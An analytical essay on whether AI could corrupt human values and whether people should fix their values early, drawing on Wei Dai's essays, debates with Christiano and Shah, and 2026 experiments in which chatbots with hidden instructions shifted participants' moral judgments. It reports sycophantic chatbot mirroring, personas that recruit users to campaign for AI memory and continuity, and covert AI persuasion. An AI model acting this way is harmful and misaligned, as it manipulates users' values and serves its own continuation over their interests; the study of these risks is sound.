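# AI manipulation of human values and the case for committing to values early

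## The worry and the terms it uses

Researchers on AI and value change study how artificial intelligence might alter what people care about, rather than what they know or buy. AI could influence people's values through conversations with chatbots, feeds that select what people read and watch, or whole environments built around what an AI system has learned about its users. Many writers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm, consider this dangerous because people could end up with values they would have rejected if they had thought them through without that influence. Some also ask whether people should commit to certain values now, before the influence grows.

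Michael Samadi's case may be an example of such a change. Samadi, an entrepreneur, talked for months with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, when it ran on the GPT-4o model. *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he called the chatbot Maya and "darling", and that the conversations led to a nonprofit, the United Foundation of AI Rights, which he founded in December 2024. Stanford CodeX's *United Foundation for AI Rights*, an entry in a directory of organisations, still listed the group as active in August 2026 and described its work as documenting potential AI sentience and developing policy on AI personhood. The Guardian, which brought the case to wider notice in August 2025, took the view that the chatbot was "simply mirroring ideas and language" from those months of talk. If so, Samadi may have been hearing some of his own thoughts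 repeated back with apparent agreement. Researchers call a related fault sycophancy, which is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

It is hard to tell whether Samadi's values changed at all. Values here are the lasting principles by which a person judges what matters. A preference can be much slighter, such as wanting to talk to the chatbot tonight instead of ringing a friend. A belief is a view about how things are, such as that the chatbot has feelings. If someone has always held that any feeling creature deserves protection, and a chatbot convinces them that it has feelings, they have a new belief but the same value. Someone who comes to care about one chatbot's survival for its own sake, whether or not it has feelings, has a new value. Either person might found the same organisation. The difference matters because evidence can correct a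 false belief, but it is much less clear what would correct a value. Samadi's case also lacks a baseline, a record or estimate of how the person's values would have developed without the influence. Without one, nobody can work out the induced preference change, which is the part of a change in preferences that the AI system's behaviour caused.

If a person's values did shift, one possible reason to call the shift bad is that it caused harm. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on chatbot personas that seem to recruit their users, Adele Lopez uses the word "parasite" only for personas that did tangible damage. This test relies on something observable, but it misses cases where a machine leads a person, without visible harm, to ideals they would once have found absurd. Applied to values generally, it would also count too many shifts as bad, since people have suffered greatly for convictions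 that others now admire.

Another answer is to check whom the new value serves. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes users of such personas who become advocates for AI rights, above all for a right to memory and continuity. The personas ask for the same thing, which is a reason for suspicion. This match alone proves little, because a campaigner for prisoners' rights may also have learned about the cause from a prisoner.

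Someone whose values changed through conversations with an AI may be unable to judge reliably whether the change was good, even though they are the obvious person to ask. They would answer using the values they held after the conversations, and if the conversations were corrupting, they may have corrupted the person's judgment too.

### Dai's two problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, gave the worry its general form in the December 2018 essay "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Dai thought the subject was neglected, and it stayed small on at least one discussion site for researchers, the AI Alignment Forum. The forum's *Human-AI Safety* page remained a stub listing seven posts, four of them by Dai, including the 2018 essay.

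One of the two problems is that well-intentioned AI systems, which the field calls "aligned" with their users, could accidentally corrupt human values. Dai describes several ways this could happen. An AI could give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development cannot keep up and their values give more or less random answers. It could invent options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of today's video games and social media. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral or philosophical arguments at a user's request.

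The remaining route is less obvious and needs no bad argument or addictive product. An honest attempt to discover what a person wants can become a search for weak points in that person's judgment. Suppose an assistant tries to find out what its user would like most by proposing options, noting which ones the user rates highly, and looking for more like them. Some options get high ratings because they are good, and others because the user misjudges them. The more options the assistant can search through, the more chances it has to find ones the user misjudges, and it can't distinguish these from the good ones by the ratings alone.

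Dai granted that new addictions and disruptive technologies would arrive even without AI, but worried that AI may advance technology faster than it improves anyone's understanding of how to handle the results. Dai suspected that several approaches to building safe AI would make this worse, because they help most with questions whose answers are easy to check, and moral philosophy has few such questions.

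The other problem is deliberate corruption. Dai expected a world of many AI systems with different owners, some of them under nobody's control. Each owner would then have a reason to use AI to shift other people's values to its own benefit, even when those people lose more than the owner gains. A company might lead customers to see loyalty to its products as part of who they are, and a government might do the same with loyalty to the state.

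### Humans as badly tested machines

Both problems are based on a comparison between human values and machine learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems have two well-known weaknesses. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to name the wrong object. Distributional shift occurs when conditions differ from those a system learned in, which can cause it to fail. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is trained in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office.

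Dai calls the human counterparts of AI safety problems "human safety problems". Issawiki suggests the modern world as a whole as the counterpart of distributional shift, since it differs greatly from the world in which human instincts evolved. It also pairs drug addiction with reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The wiki calls its table of such pairs speculative and "probably a dumb idea". The same page quotes a description of the human being as "a really badly designed AI", safe only in the sense of having passed certain tests on a narrow range of inputs.

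Dai's best illustration is a future player who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch the game off? Does it help to save it first, even if the player never intends to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in other copies? Moral instinct developed among people and animals that exist once and die once, so it offers little guidance here. Leaving the game running to be safe doesn't solve the problem either, since that could waste resources that might have done more good elsewhere.

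Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked what the comparison added, since everyone agrees that people behave badly on some inputs and the available remedies look quite different from those for machines. Dai answered that it had changed an estimate of how much goes wrong. Dai had previously pictured human judgment as software with bugs in rare cases, but now pictured it as working in a small, hard-to-define region with bad behaviour all around it. That is a much stronger claim, and an analogy can only suggest where to look for evidence, not establish it.

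Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go horribly wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. But people, unlike typical image classifiers, can also reason explicitly and know the limits of their knowledge, which should let them notice when they face something like an adversarial example.

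Dai replied that arguments can mislead explicit reasoning too. Reasoning is often wrong in the short run. Given enough time and friendly company, it might eventually reach the right answer, though perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at it. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But the check fails when both err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or when someone is confident enough in one to overrule the other. Dai thought the check had worked too poorly, even against human persuaders, to prevent Nazism and cults.

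Shah mostly agreed, but added in favour of reasoning that it has taken people into environments very far from those of their ancestors, whereas the adversarial examples that fool machines are very close to their training data. This is a good answer to worries about accidental distributional shift, but a weaker one to worries about an opponent. Someone who judges ninety-nine arguments in a hundred correctly does well in ordinary life, but badly against an opponent who can search for the hundredth. Adding a second judge may not fix this, because Shah also reported that adversarial examples made for one image classifier tend to fool others with a different design.

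Greater intelligence may not remove this weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, raised the possibility that even superintelligent systems can never be made fully robust to adversarial inputs. It proposed either making machines harder to fool or designing arrangements that stay safe even if someone can fool the machines. Similarly, people could become better at resisting manipulation, or they could try to make less depend on their resistance, for example by fixing their values early.

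### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai argues that attackers have the advantage because they can measure their success more easily than defenders can. An AI system that sets out to change someone's values can check whether the target now professes the new values or has started doing things that benefit the attacker. It can try a message, check the result, adjust and try again, and machine learning is very good at this kind of problem. A system that defends the same person has to decide, message by message, which attempts to influence them are manipulation and which are useful information or honest discussion, and it has no comparable test. A true story about a suffering child and an invented one may move the listener equally, and a good argument and a successful trick can both change someone's mind. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works in a wrongful way, though accounts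 differ on what makes it wrongful.

The advantage is probably smaller for values than for behaviour. A click or a donation is easy to count. Whether a person holds a new principle, and will still hold it in five years under pressure, is much harder to observe, and an attacker who trains on clicks may get nothing more lasting than clicks. Christiano, who disagreed with Dai about how urgent all this was, nevertheless accepted that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. (Deliberation here means working out, alone or with others, what one wants and thinks right.)

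Cutting off all outside contact would certainly work as a defence, provided it included contact with other people, who might be passing on what an AI system told them. Dai rejected this because moral development depends on hearing from others. People who are sure of their values, and want only to maximise their god's glory or the pace of technology, can tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds without losing anything they care about. But people who are unsure what is right need those messages. Those with simple and settled values therefore have an advantage in a contest over values. This also makes committing early attractive, because people who are no longer open to persuasion are much easier to defend.

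A reader of Dai's essay objected that a sufficiently intelligent and well-meaning AI would recognise these risks itself and take care. Dai was unconvinced, because such an AI would sometimes face choices it could not settle without consulting its user, and the consultation might itself corrupt the user's values. A very cautious AI could end up paralysed, while a less cautious one could do damage despite trying hard to avoid it.

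### Drift, lock-in and the two questions

Values also change without AI or a manipulator. Value drift is gradual change in values that nobody chose, whether good or bad. For example, someone might take a demanding job to support their family and, twenty years later, care more about their professional standing than their family, without ever having decided to. Value lock-in is the opposite, where a set of values stays in control for a very long time and is very hard to reverse. An example would be a world government that permanently assigned AI systems to enforce its founding creed, with no procedure for amending it.

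Early value commitment means deliberately fixing some or all values now, so that later influence cannot change which values guide action. The commitment can be modest, as when a parliament writes a ban on torture into the constitution so that an ordinary majority cannot repeal it, but leaves its successors free on other questions. A larger commitment, backed by machines that run without rest and keep the same goals, could turn into lock-in.

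Calling a change "corruption" assumes that values can go wrong, and another of Dai's readers asked how they could. A classifier that calls a cat a dog is wrong because the animal is a cat, but if a person's values are themselves the standard, it is unclear what they could fail to match. The answer depends partly on a dispute in moral philosophy. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes, so slavery would be wrong even if every living person had been persuaded to approve of it. Moral anti-realism denies this. An anti-realist may condemn slavery just as strongly, but thinks the judgment ultimately rests on attitudes or standards that people hold. A realist can say that a corrupted person has moved away from the moral truth, while an anti-realist needs another standard, perhaps the person's other values.

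Dai did not choose between the two views, but observed that values learned in childhood about familiar situations, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. Values that come from applying old judgments to alien situations look more like the cosmic-ray kind. The observation is appealing, but it offers no procedure for telling the two kinds apart, and childhood lessons can be arbitrary too.

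A working definition need not settle the dispute. Corruption of values is a change the person would not endorse under suitable conditions, which still have to be specified. Endorsed change is change the person accepts, by a standard that has to be stated each time. One commenter on Dai's essay doubted that the distinction was useful, arguing that if people can never recognise when their values misfire, nothing can be done, and if they can, they were never really vulnerable. This argument overlooks that people can be vulnerable at some times and not others, and that other people can notice their mistakes. For example, a gambler may see the mistake clearly on Sunday morning but be helpless on Saturday night, while a friend may see it on both days.

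This worry raises two questions. The first is whether the threat of AI influence justifies committing to values early, given that the values people would commit to today may also be mistaken. The second is how anyone can tell endorsed change from corruption, when the person best placed to judge may be the one the influence has altered. The case for early commitment depends on both questions, because if people could reliably tell the two kinds of change apart, they could refuse the corrupting kind and would have much less reason to commit early.

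## The argument for fixing values early

Someone who shares Dai's worry can get from it to early commitment in a few steps. The reasoning treats the present as a closing window, a time when people can still act on values they would recognise as their own. It has five premises:

1. AI will become able to change people's values on a large scale.
2. Many of these changes will be ones the people would not endorse.
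3. The people affected will not notice, or will not want to go back.
4. People can commit to values now, or will be able to soon.
5. A commitment made later would fix the corrupted values.

The conclusion is that people should fix at least their most important values before AI influence grows much further.

Dai's 2018 essay supports the claims that AI will be able to change human values and that many of the changes will be unwelcome. *Value drift threat models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, holds that a fast and permanent change of surroundings is enough to cause such changes, even without a manipulator.

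Dai also doubts that people recover from bad ideas. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Dai described several people close to Dai who had become certain that the recent American presidential election had been stolen. Dai could not talk them out of it, and had previously thought one of them sensible enough to manage a good deal of Dai's money. The story shows how firmly a false belief can take hold, but the people who held it may have valued fair elections as much as ever.

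The claim that people can commit to values soon comes mostly from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, would make it possible to preserve detailed values for an extremely long time. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that this process could begin before AGI. A government that can keep itself in power for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it is probably possible already.

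In August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. That same month, MacAskill expected events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how valuable the long-run future will be. If he is right, the opportunity to influence that future may be shrinking, but most of the variance will still be unsettled in 2100.

The last premise follows from the others, because people who cannot tell that their values have gone wrong will use whatever tools they have to protect those values. In 2021, Dai described how bad ideas persuade people, who then ask their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Some values are even self-protecting, as in MacAskill's example of a person who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that wish.

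Timing is a weak point in the argument. People can usually undo the commitments available today, such as constitutions, treaties and vows, if they change their minds, so these would not bind a population whose values AI had already altered. Commitments strong enough to do so probably need advanced AI, and may therefore arrive together with the influence they are supposed to prevent. People could start with a weak commitment and strengthen it over time, as in MacAskill's example of the government, but AI may already have influenced them by the time they strengthen it.

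None of the writers who supply these premises defends the full conclusion. MacAskill comes closest, remarking that not locking in one's values "might seem morally reckless", since fascists might take over later. But MacAskill is explaining why powerful people will probably try to lock in their values, and adds that a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Robin Hanson's blog, quotes MacAskill's own advice, which is to make as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in. MacAskill's ideal is for humanity to spend centuries in a "long reflection", safe from catastrophe and free to debate what a good society would be. Dai would rather pause AI development, and Christiano is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment.

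### If there is no moral truth

Anti-realism seems to strengthen the case for commitment. If there are no moral truths, people who stop changing their values don't miss any discoveries. Any change also looks like a loss by their current standards. Suppose someone who cares about wild animals could either keep that concern for life or join friends who will gradually replace it with a love of fast cars. Keeping the concern will almost always look better by this person's current values, because people who love fast cars do less for animals.

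This reasoning applies whether or not the new value is bad or the result of manipulation, so it counts against every change of values, including changes people welcome. It also leaves out the fact that most people want to find out whether they are mistaken by their own standards, and expect to change their minds about some things. Freezing their values would frustrate that wish, which is one of the values they hold now.

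An example from moral philosophy shows why an anti-realist might want to keep thinking. Someone believes it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but sees nothing wrong with buying the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. They can find no morally relevant difference between the two cases, so their judgments conflict. Locking in all these judgments would make the conflict permanent, which would be a problem even if no moral truth existed.

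*The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, another online discussion, makes a similar point about history. One participant asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in their morals. Most people today are glad they could not. If that reaction makes sense without what the discussion calls an "Inherent Essence Of Goodness", so does the hope that people will keep improving on today's values.

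A Roman who valued conquest and slavery, however, would have seen much of later history as decline, and by Roman standards would have been right to prevent it. The anti-realist case therefore depends on whose standards count. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a philosophical post about major life decisions, raises the same problem for someone who may become a parent. Their present values favour staying childless, but becoming a parent would probably give them values that favour having the child. The anti-realist argument for commitment assumes that a decision should follow the values held when making it, rather than those held when living with the results, and that assumption needs a justification.

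The appeal to reflection also has limits. It gives no reason to wait to people who don't want to reconsider anything. People who do want to reconsider want to change their minds for good reasons, so they can object to manipulation on that basis. For them, anti-realism supports protecting their ability to think things through, and perhaps committing to that protection early, while leaving the conclusions open.

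### If there is moral truth

Moral realists have another reason to fix values early. People may already know some moral truths, such as that slavery is wrong, and persuasive AI could lead later generations to abandon them. Building those truths into law or machines would protect this knowledge.

Committing to values early risks making errors permanent along with the truths. Roman moralists were confident too, and a realist has to accept that someone can hold a value sincerely, after long reflection, and still be wrong. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, an essay on what to do with powerful AI, therefore favours a process that leaves room for moral growth and does not preserve humanity's present mistakes for ever. It argues that once nobody is about to destroy the world with AGI, humanity can take as long as it needs before committing to anything.

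Waiting can also end in permanent error, but only if society's values are corrupted and someone then locks them in. A successful commitment today makes today's errors permanent immediately. For a realist, this favours waiting, provided that people remain able to find the truth.

Dai doubts that they will. In comments from about 2026, Dai returns to the worry that AI will help less with philosophy than with other subjects, and adds that AI could still be very good at producing plausible arguments and convincing people of them. Philosophy might then go backwards while science and technology speed up, and a realist who waited for moral knowledge to improve would gain nothing by waiting.

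### A simple model

Whether to commit depends on how good present values are and how much people would lose by leaving them open. A small model makes the comparison explicit. Let 1 be the value of a future in which people deliberate well and act on their conclusions. Let *v* be the value of a future in which people fix their present values now, and let *L* be the share of value they should expect to lose if they wait. Waiting is then worth 1 − *L*, and committing is better only if

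*v* > 1 − *L*.

If present values would achieve 70% of what good deliberation could, for example, commitment makes sense only if waiting would lose more than 30%.

In 2021, Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value would be lost because people fail to deliberate correctly, and guessed over 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from "hard" ones. Neither was estimating the cost of leaving values open or arguing for commitment, so their figures are only illustrative here.

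| Guess | Share lost by waiting (*L*) | Commit only if *v* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, both kinds of failure | 20% | 0.8 |
| Christiano, hard failures only | 10% | 0.9 |
| Dai | over 50% | a figure below 0.5 |

The middle row is included because Christiano thought the easy failures would come mainly from people's ability to lock in a poor view, which makes premature commitment part of the loss. A society that avoided it would escape most of that 10%, and present values would then have to be about 90% as good as the results of careful deliberation to justify fixing them. Few people who know the history of moral opinion would be confident that they are.

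Dai's higher figure partly reflects a view about where good habits of reasoning come from. Dai suggested that modern standards of argument and evidence spread largely because the societies that had them won wars or grew rich, and other societies copied them or lost out. Without such competition, standards might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do. Christiano saw little evidence for the permanent backsliding that Dai feared, and Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to get, since nobody can observe the far future. If Dai is right, committing to values early has its own risk, because a society that then faced no competition could lose the habits of thought it needs to apply those values sensibly.

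Later estimates are more pessimistic. MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. MacAskill later raised this to between 5% and 10%, according to a passage Dai quotes in the comments from about 2026. Dai reported being similarly pessimistic but did not want to give a number.

With MacAskill's later figure for the value of waiting, the formula favors committing to any values that would achieve more than a tenth of the ideal. Present values may not meet even this low standard. MacAskill also thinks that futures under human control, all equally easy to imagine today, probably differ enormously in value. If so, values chosen in a hurry would be unlikely to come close to the best. *v* and *L* are also related. The worse people are at reasoning about values, the more they stand to lose by waiting,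 but the less reason they have to trust the values they hold now.

The formula also leaves out the option of committing later. Suppose another decade of thought would raise the worth of people's values from *v* to *w*, but corruption would ruin them first with probability *c*. Committing now is then better only if *v* > (1 − *c*)*w*. With invented numbers of 0.6 for *v* and 0.75 for *w*, the two options are equal when the probability of corruption is 20%. At 10%, waiting is worth 0.675 and is better. At 30%, it is worth only 0.525, so committing now is better. The closing-window argument therefore works only if corruption comes quickly, before further thought has had time to improve people's values.

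A pause in AI development would lower that probability without fixing any values, which may be why Dai prefers it. Dai also rejects the idea that the world can pause only once and should save the pause for when AI is more useful. An early pause could set a precedent and make later ones easier.

### How large is the threat from persuasion?

The figures above cover every way in which people might deliberate badly. The closing-window argument is mainly about one of them, influence by AI, and Dai and Shah disagree widely about how large that risk is. In an exchange from the early 2020s, Shah estimated that AI persuasion was about 100 times less likely than an alignment failure to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. Dai calculated that if the risk from misalignment was 10%, Shah's ratio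 implied a 0.1% risk from persuasion, and Shah agreed that this was about right. By the same calculation, Dai's ratio implies a risk between 2% and 10%.

Shah called such numbers "very fake" but gave reasons for the low one. For an existential catastrophe, people would have to use AI for powerful persuasion, the AI would have to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion (or people would have to neglect their defences), and the damage would have to be severe enough. Shah also expected a similar amount of discussion to turn up 10 to 300 other dangers that looked about as plausible, and they could not all be likely.

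Shah's definition of the risk lowers the figure further because it counts only catastrophes that would not have happened if someone had solved persuasion and changed nothing else. A world that let persuasion get so far out of hand would probably be bad at cooperating in general, and some other problem might have ruined it anyway. This is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but it can make a threat look small because other threats exist. If a patient had two diseases that would each have been fatal, neither would count on this measure, since curing only one would not have saved the patient.

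The two also disagreed about whether AI could defend people against persuasion. Shah imagined an assistant that warns its user when a letter is one-sided and explains that other letters could have convinced them of the opposite. Dai replied that people can fall for bad counterarguments too. If an assistant can always find a persuasive case for the other side, it could give the same warning about every letter, and the user would learn little about any particular one.

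The model measures lost value, not the chance of catastrophe, so neither estimate can be put directly into it. Persuasion could make the future much worse without causing a catastrophe in Shah's sense. But if Shah is roughly right, most of the loss from bad deliberation comes from causes other than AI persuasion, and fear of persuasion is by itself a poor reason to freeze anyone's values.

### Status contests

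Dai expects many people to lock in their values whether or not it is wise. Groups often reward members for loyalty to a cause, and AI could offer a new way to prove that loyalty. A few members might ask an AI system to make their convictions permanent and win admiration for it, and others might copy them to avoid losing status. Dai compares this to past "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to be the most committed. People could lock in their values through many small requests or in a sudden wave.

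Shah agreed that people would use AI to compete for status but doubted that most would give up the ability to change their minds. Shah argued that the values that earn status change over time, as in a shift from atheism to anti-racism, and that someone who had fixed the old values would then do badly. Dai answered that this assumes more foresight than most people have, because they respond to the rewards they see around them now.

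MacAskill's essay supports Dai on this point. It describes a future in which people can edit their own beliefs and preferences, and social pressure leads even moderate people to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views their community condemns. Religious or political extremists might go further and choose a loyalty that no evidence could weaken. There is no direct evidence for these predictions, since nobody can yet edit a mind this way. Dai's mechanism would not need such powerful tools, and an AI system that filters out opposing views on request might be enough.

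If Dai is right, some people will conclude that they should lock in their values before their rivals do. But each group that did so would give the others the same reason to follow, and the world could end up with many fixed creeds that nobody had examined properly. Christiano proposed restrictions on binding commitments to prevent this sort of outcome. He thought that totalitarian governments accounted for only a small part of the danger, and was unsure whether a global democracy would be any better at avoiding it.

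### Culture that no longer needs people

Values could also change without a persuader or a contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which culture stops depending on people. It treats ideas, customs and values as things that spread, compete and die out, somewhat as species do. Until now, all of them have depended on people to survive and spread. Useful ideas often spread because they helped the communities that held them. Harmful ones could spread too, but those that badly damaged their communities tended to disappear when the communities failed.

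AI could weaken both effects. Once AI systems write many of the songs, stories and arguments, choose which ones people see, and exchange them with one another, an idea can succeed because it is easy for machines to process and pass on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material entered later models' training data. Models from other companies could then reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting.

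They also expect cultural change to speed up, leaving societies less time to learn to resist harmful ideas. In the worst case, an ideology could severely harm people and still flourish, because its survival would no longer depend on them.

The evidence for this is still thin. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from reappearing, which suggests that people still have a good deal of control. Kulveit and colleagues also give no date by which culture would stop depending on people.

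If values do change in this way, early commitment by individuals would offer little protection. A woman might keep her principles all her life while AI tutors and companions teach her grandchildren different ones. The change might also be too gradual for anyone to tell when it was nearly too late to commit. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure how much influence people are losing and for efforts to protect that influence, but they do not propose fixing values.

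## Experiments on whether AI conversation shifts what people value

The closing-window argument begins with the premise that AI will become able to change people's values on a large scale. Experiments can test part of this premise. Researchers measure what people think, have some of them talk to an AI system while others do something else, and then measure again. If the groups are assigned at random, a later difference between them is good evidence that the conversation caused it. Most of these experiments concern political opinions, but a few from 2026 come closer to measuring values.

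### A chatbot that argues toward the midpoint

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants were shown eight moderately wrong acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. After rating an act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

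In four of the eight rounds, the participant discussed the act with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. The chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, the midpoint of the scale, and for strictness if it was below 5. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It argued for strictness by bringing up foreseeable harm or the duties that come with a role, and for leniency by bringing up the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of repairing the damage. In the other four rounds, which served as controls, a second chatbot talked about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

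| Push | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later | Effect size (*d*), just after | Effect size (*d*), two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| More lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| None (control) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 | – | – |

The first row has fewer people because 21 of the 47 never gave a low rating to an act that the chatbot then discussed. Cohen's *d* divides a change by a measure of how widely scores vary, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. These effects are very large by that standard, but the ratings changed modestly, by 1.25 points toward strictness and half a point toward leniency on a nine-point scale. The raw changes are a safer guide because *d* also depends on which measure of variation is used. Using the spread of the opening ratings, the immediate effects are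 about 1.4 and 0.7, and the largest figure in the table falls from 2.27 (2.07 in the paper's abstract) to about 1.7.

Teng and colleagues also say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved a little further, but their tests showed no reliable difference between the second and third ratings in either direction.

### Regression to the mean

The experiment's design could produce similar numbers even if the chatbot persuaded no one. Suppose someone's rating of the teacher with the ruler is usually around 4, but on the day of the experiment they happen to answer 3. If asked again, they are more likely to say 4 than 2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, regression to the mean would move ratings in the same direction as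 successful persuasion.

The steady control average does not rule this out, because it mixes acts that people first rated high with acts they first rated low. If the high ratings fell while the low ones rose, the changes would cancel out.

In a supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the control acts into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5, and compared each group with the pushed acts that started on the same side. Immediately after the conversations, ratings of the pushed acts had moved, while ratings of the matching controls had not. The evidence is fairly good for the strict direction (p = 0.008, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if there were no real effect) and marginal for the lenient one (p = 0.045). So the conversations probably had some immediate persuasive effect.

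The two-week result is less secure. By then the high-rated controls had fallen, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression, and the low-rated controls had risen slightly. These shifts were in the same directions as the chatbot's persuasion, so part of the apparently lasting change might have happened without it. Teng and colleagues infer that the persuasion lasted from the fact that the pushed ratings held steady between the second and third tests. A better test would compare how far the pushed acts and their matching controls moved between the first rating and the last, but the supplement does not report one.

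The cats-and-dogs conversations are also a weak control, because they gave participants no reason to think further about the act. Five minutes of thought might soften an extreme rating regardless of who the participant was talking to. A chatbot that discussed the same act without trying to change the participant's rating would have separated the effect of persuasion from the effect of further thought.

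Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the influence, because they rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, and it would have been more informative to ask participants directly at the end whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

### A changed verdict and a changed value

The paper's title refers to moral values, but the ratings are judgments of particular cases. Someone who lowers the manager's score from 8 to 7 may care about fairness as much as before, but now think the manager was under pressure from the family. Most of the chatbot's suggested arguments concern motives, circumstances and consequences, which can change a judgment without changing the value behind it. A changed value should also affect judgments of cases that nobody discussed. Someone who had come to care less about favouritism would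 also mind it less in a football team or a courtroom, but Teng and colleagues retested only the eight original acts.

The punishment ratings are weak evidence of how far the change spread, and they moved inconsistently. Overall, they shifted modestly in the direction the chatbot had argued for just after the conversations, but this shift had disappeared two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, the ratings went from 3.23 before the conversation to 3.94 just after it and 4.25 two weeks later, and only the last figure was reliably higher than the first. When it had argued for leniency, they did not reliably change. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that psychologists regard punishment as a separate judgment. Both points are fair, but if changing people's answers to one question barely affects their answers to the next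 question about the same act, it has probably not changed anything as general as a value.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues came closer to testing values in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One was deontological, reasoning from moral rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. The other was utilitarian and looked for the outcome with the greatest overall benefit. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

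Half the dilemmas describe a harmful act that leads to the best outcome, and half describe a similar act that does not. Each person gets two scores, calculated from *p*, the share of acts they reject in the first kind of dilemma, and *q*, the share they reject in the second. The utilitarian score, *U* = *q* − *p*, measures how much outcomes sway the person. The deontological score, *D* = *p*/(1 − *U*), measures how often the person rejects harm when outcomes do not sway them. Someone who rejects half the acts in the first kind and nine-tenths in the second has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83. A person can become more attentive to outcomes (a higher *U*) without becoming less attached to rules (a lower *D*).

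Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Regression to the mean cannot easily explain this, because people were randomly assigned to a chatbot and the groups started with nearly the same scores. Memory might explain some of the remaining gap, since the last test repeated the same 20 dilemmas and people may have recalled their earlier conclusions.

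In the second experiment, 274 Americans also gave their views after the conversations on 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and limits on gun ownership. People who had talked with the rule-based chatbot had higher deontological scores, and higher scores were associated with less support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the eleven. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect on policy views.

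This is the best evidence so far that a conversation with AI can change something more general than a single verdict. The analysis estimates how much of the effect on policy views came from the change in moral scores, but it cannot rule out that the conversations changed something else that influenced both. Higher scores were associated with opposition to abortion rights and gun limits, but also to compulsory military service and harsher interrogation of terrorists. This looks more like wariness of drastic new measures than adoption of a particular ideology. Lyu and colleagues similarly suggest that people who think in terms of rules avoid endorsing an action that might be wrong, and so prefer to leave things as they are. They did not check whether the changes in policy views lasted.

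### Priorities that shifted for a few minutes

A different approach is to ask about values directly and use chatbots that are not trying to persuade anyone. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from people seeking advice online. In one, someone must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then filled in part of a standard values questionnaire. It describes a series of people, and participants rated how much "like me" each one was, from 1 to 6.

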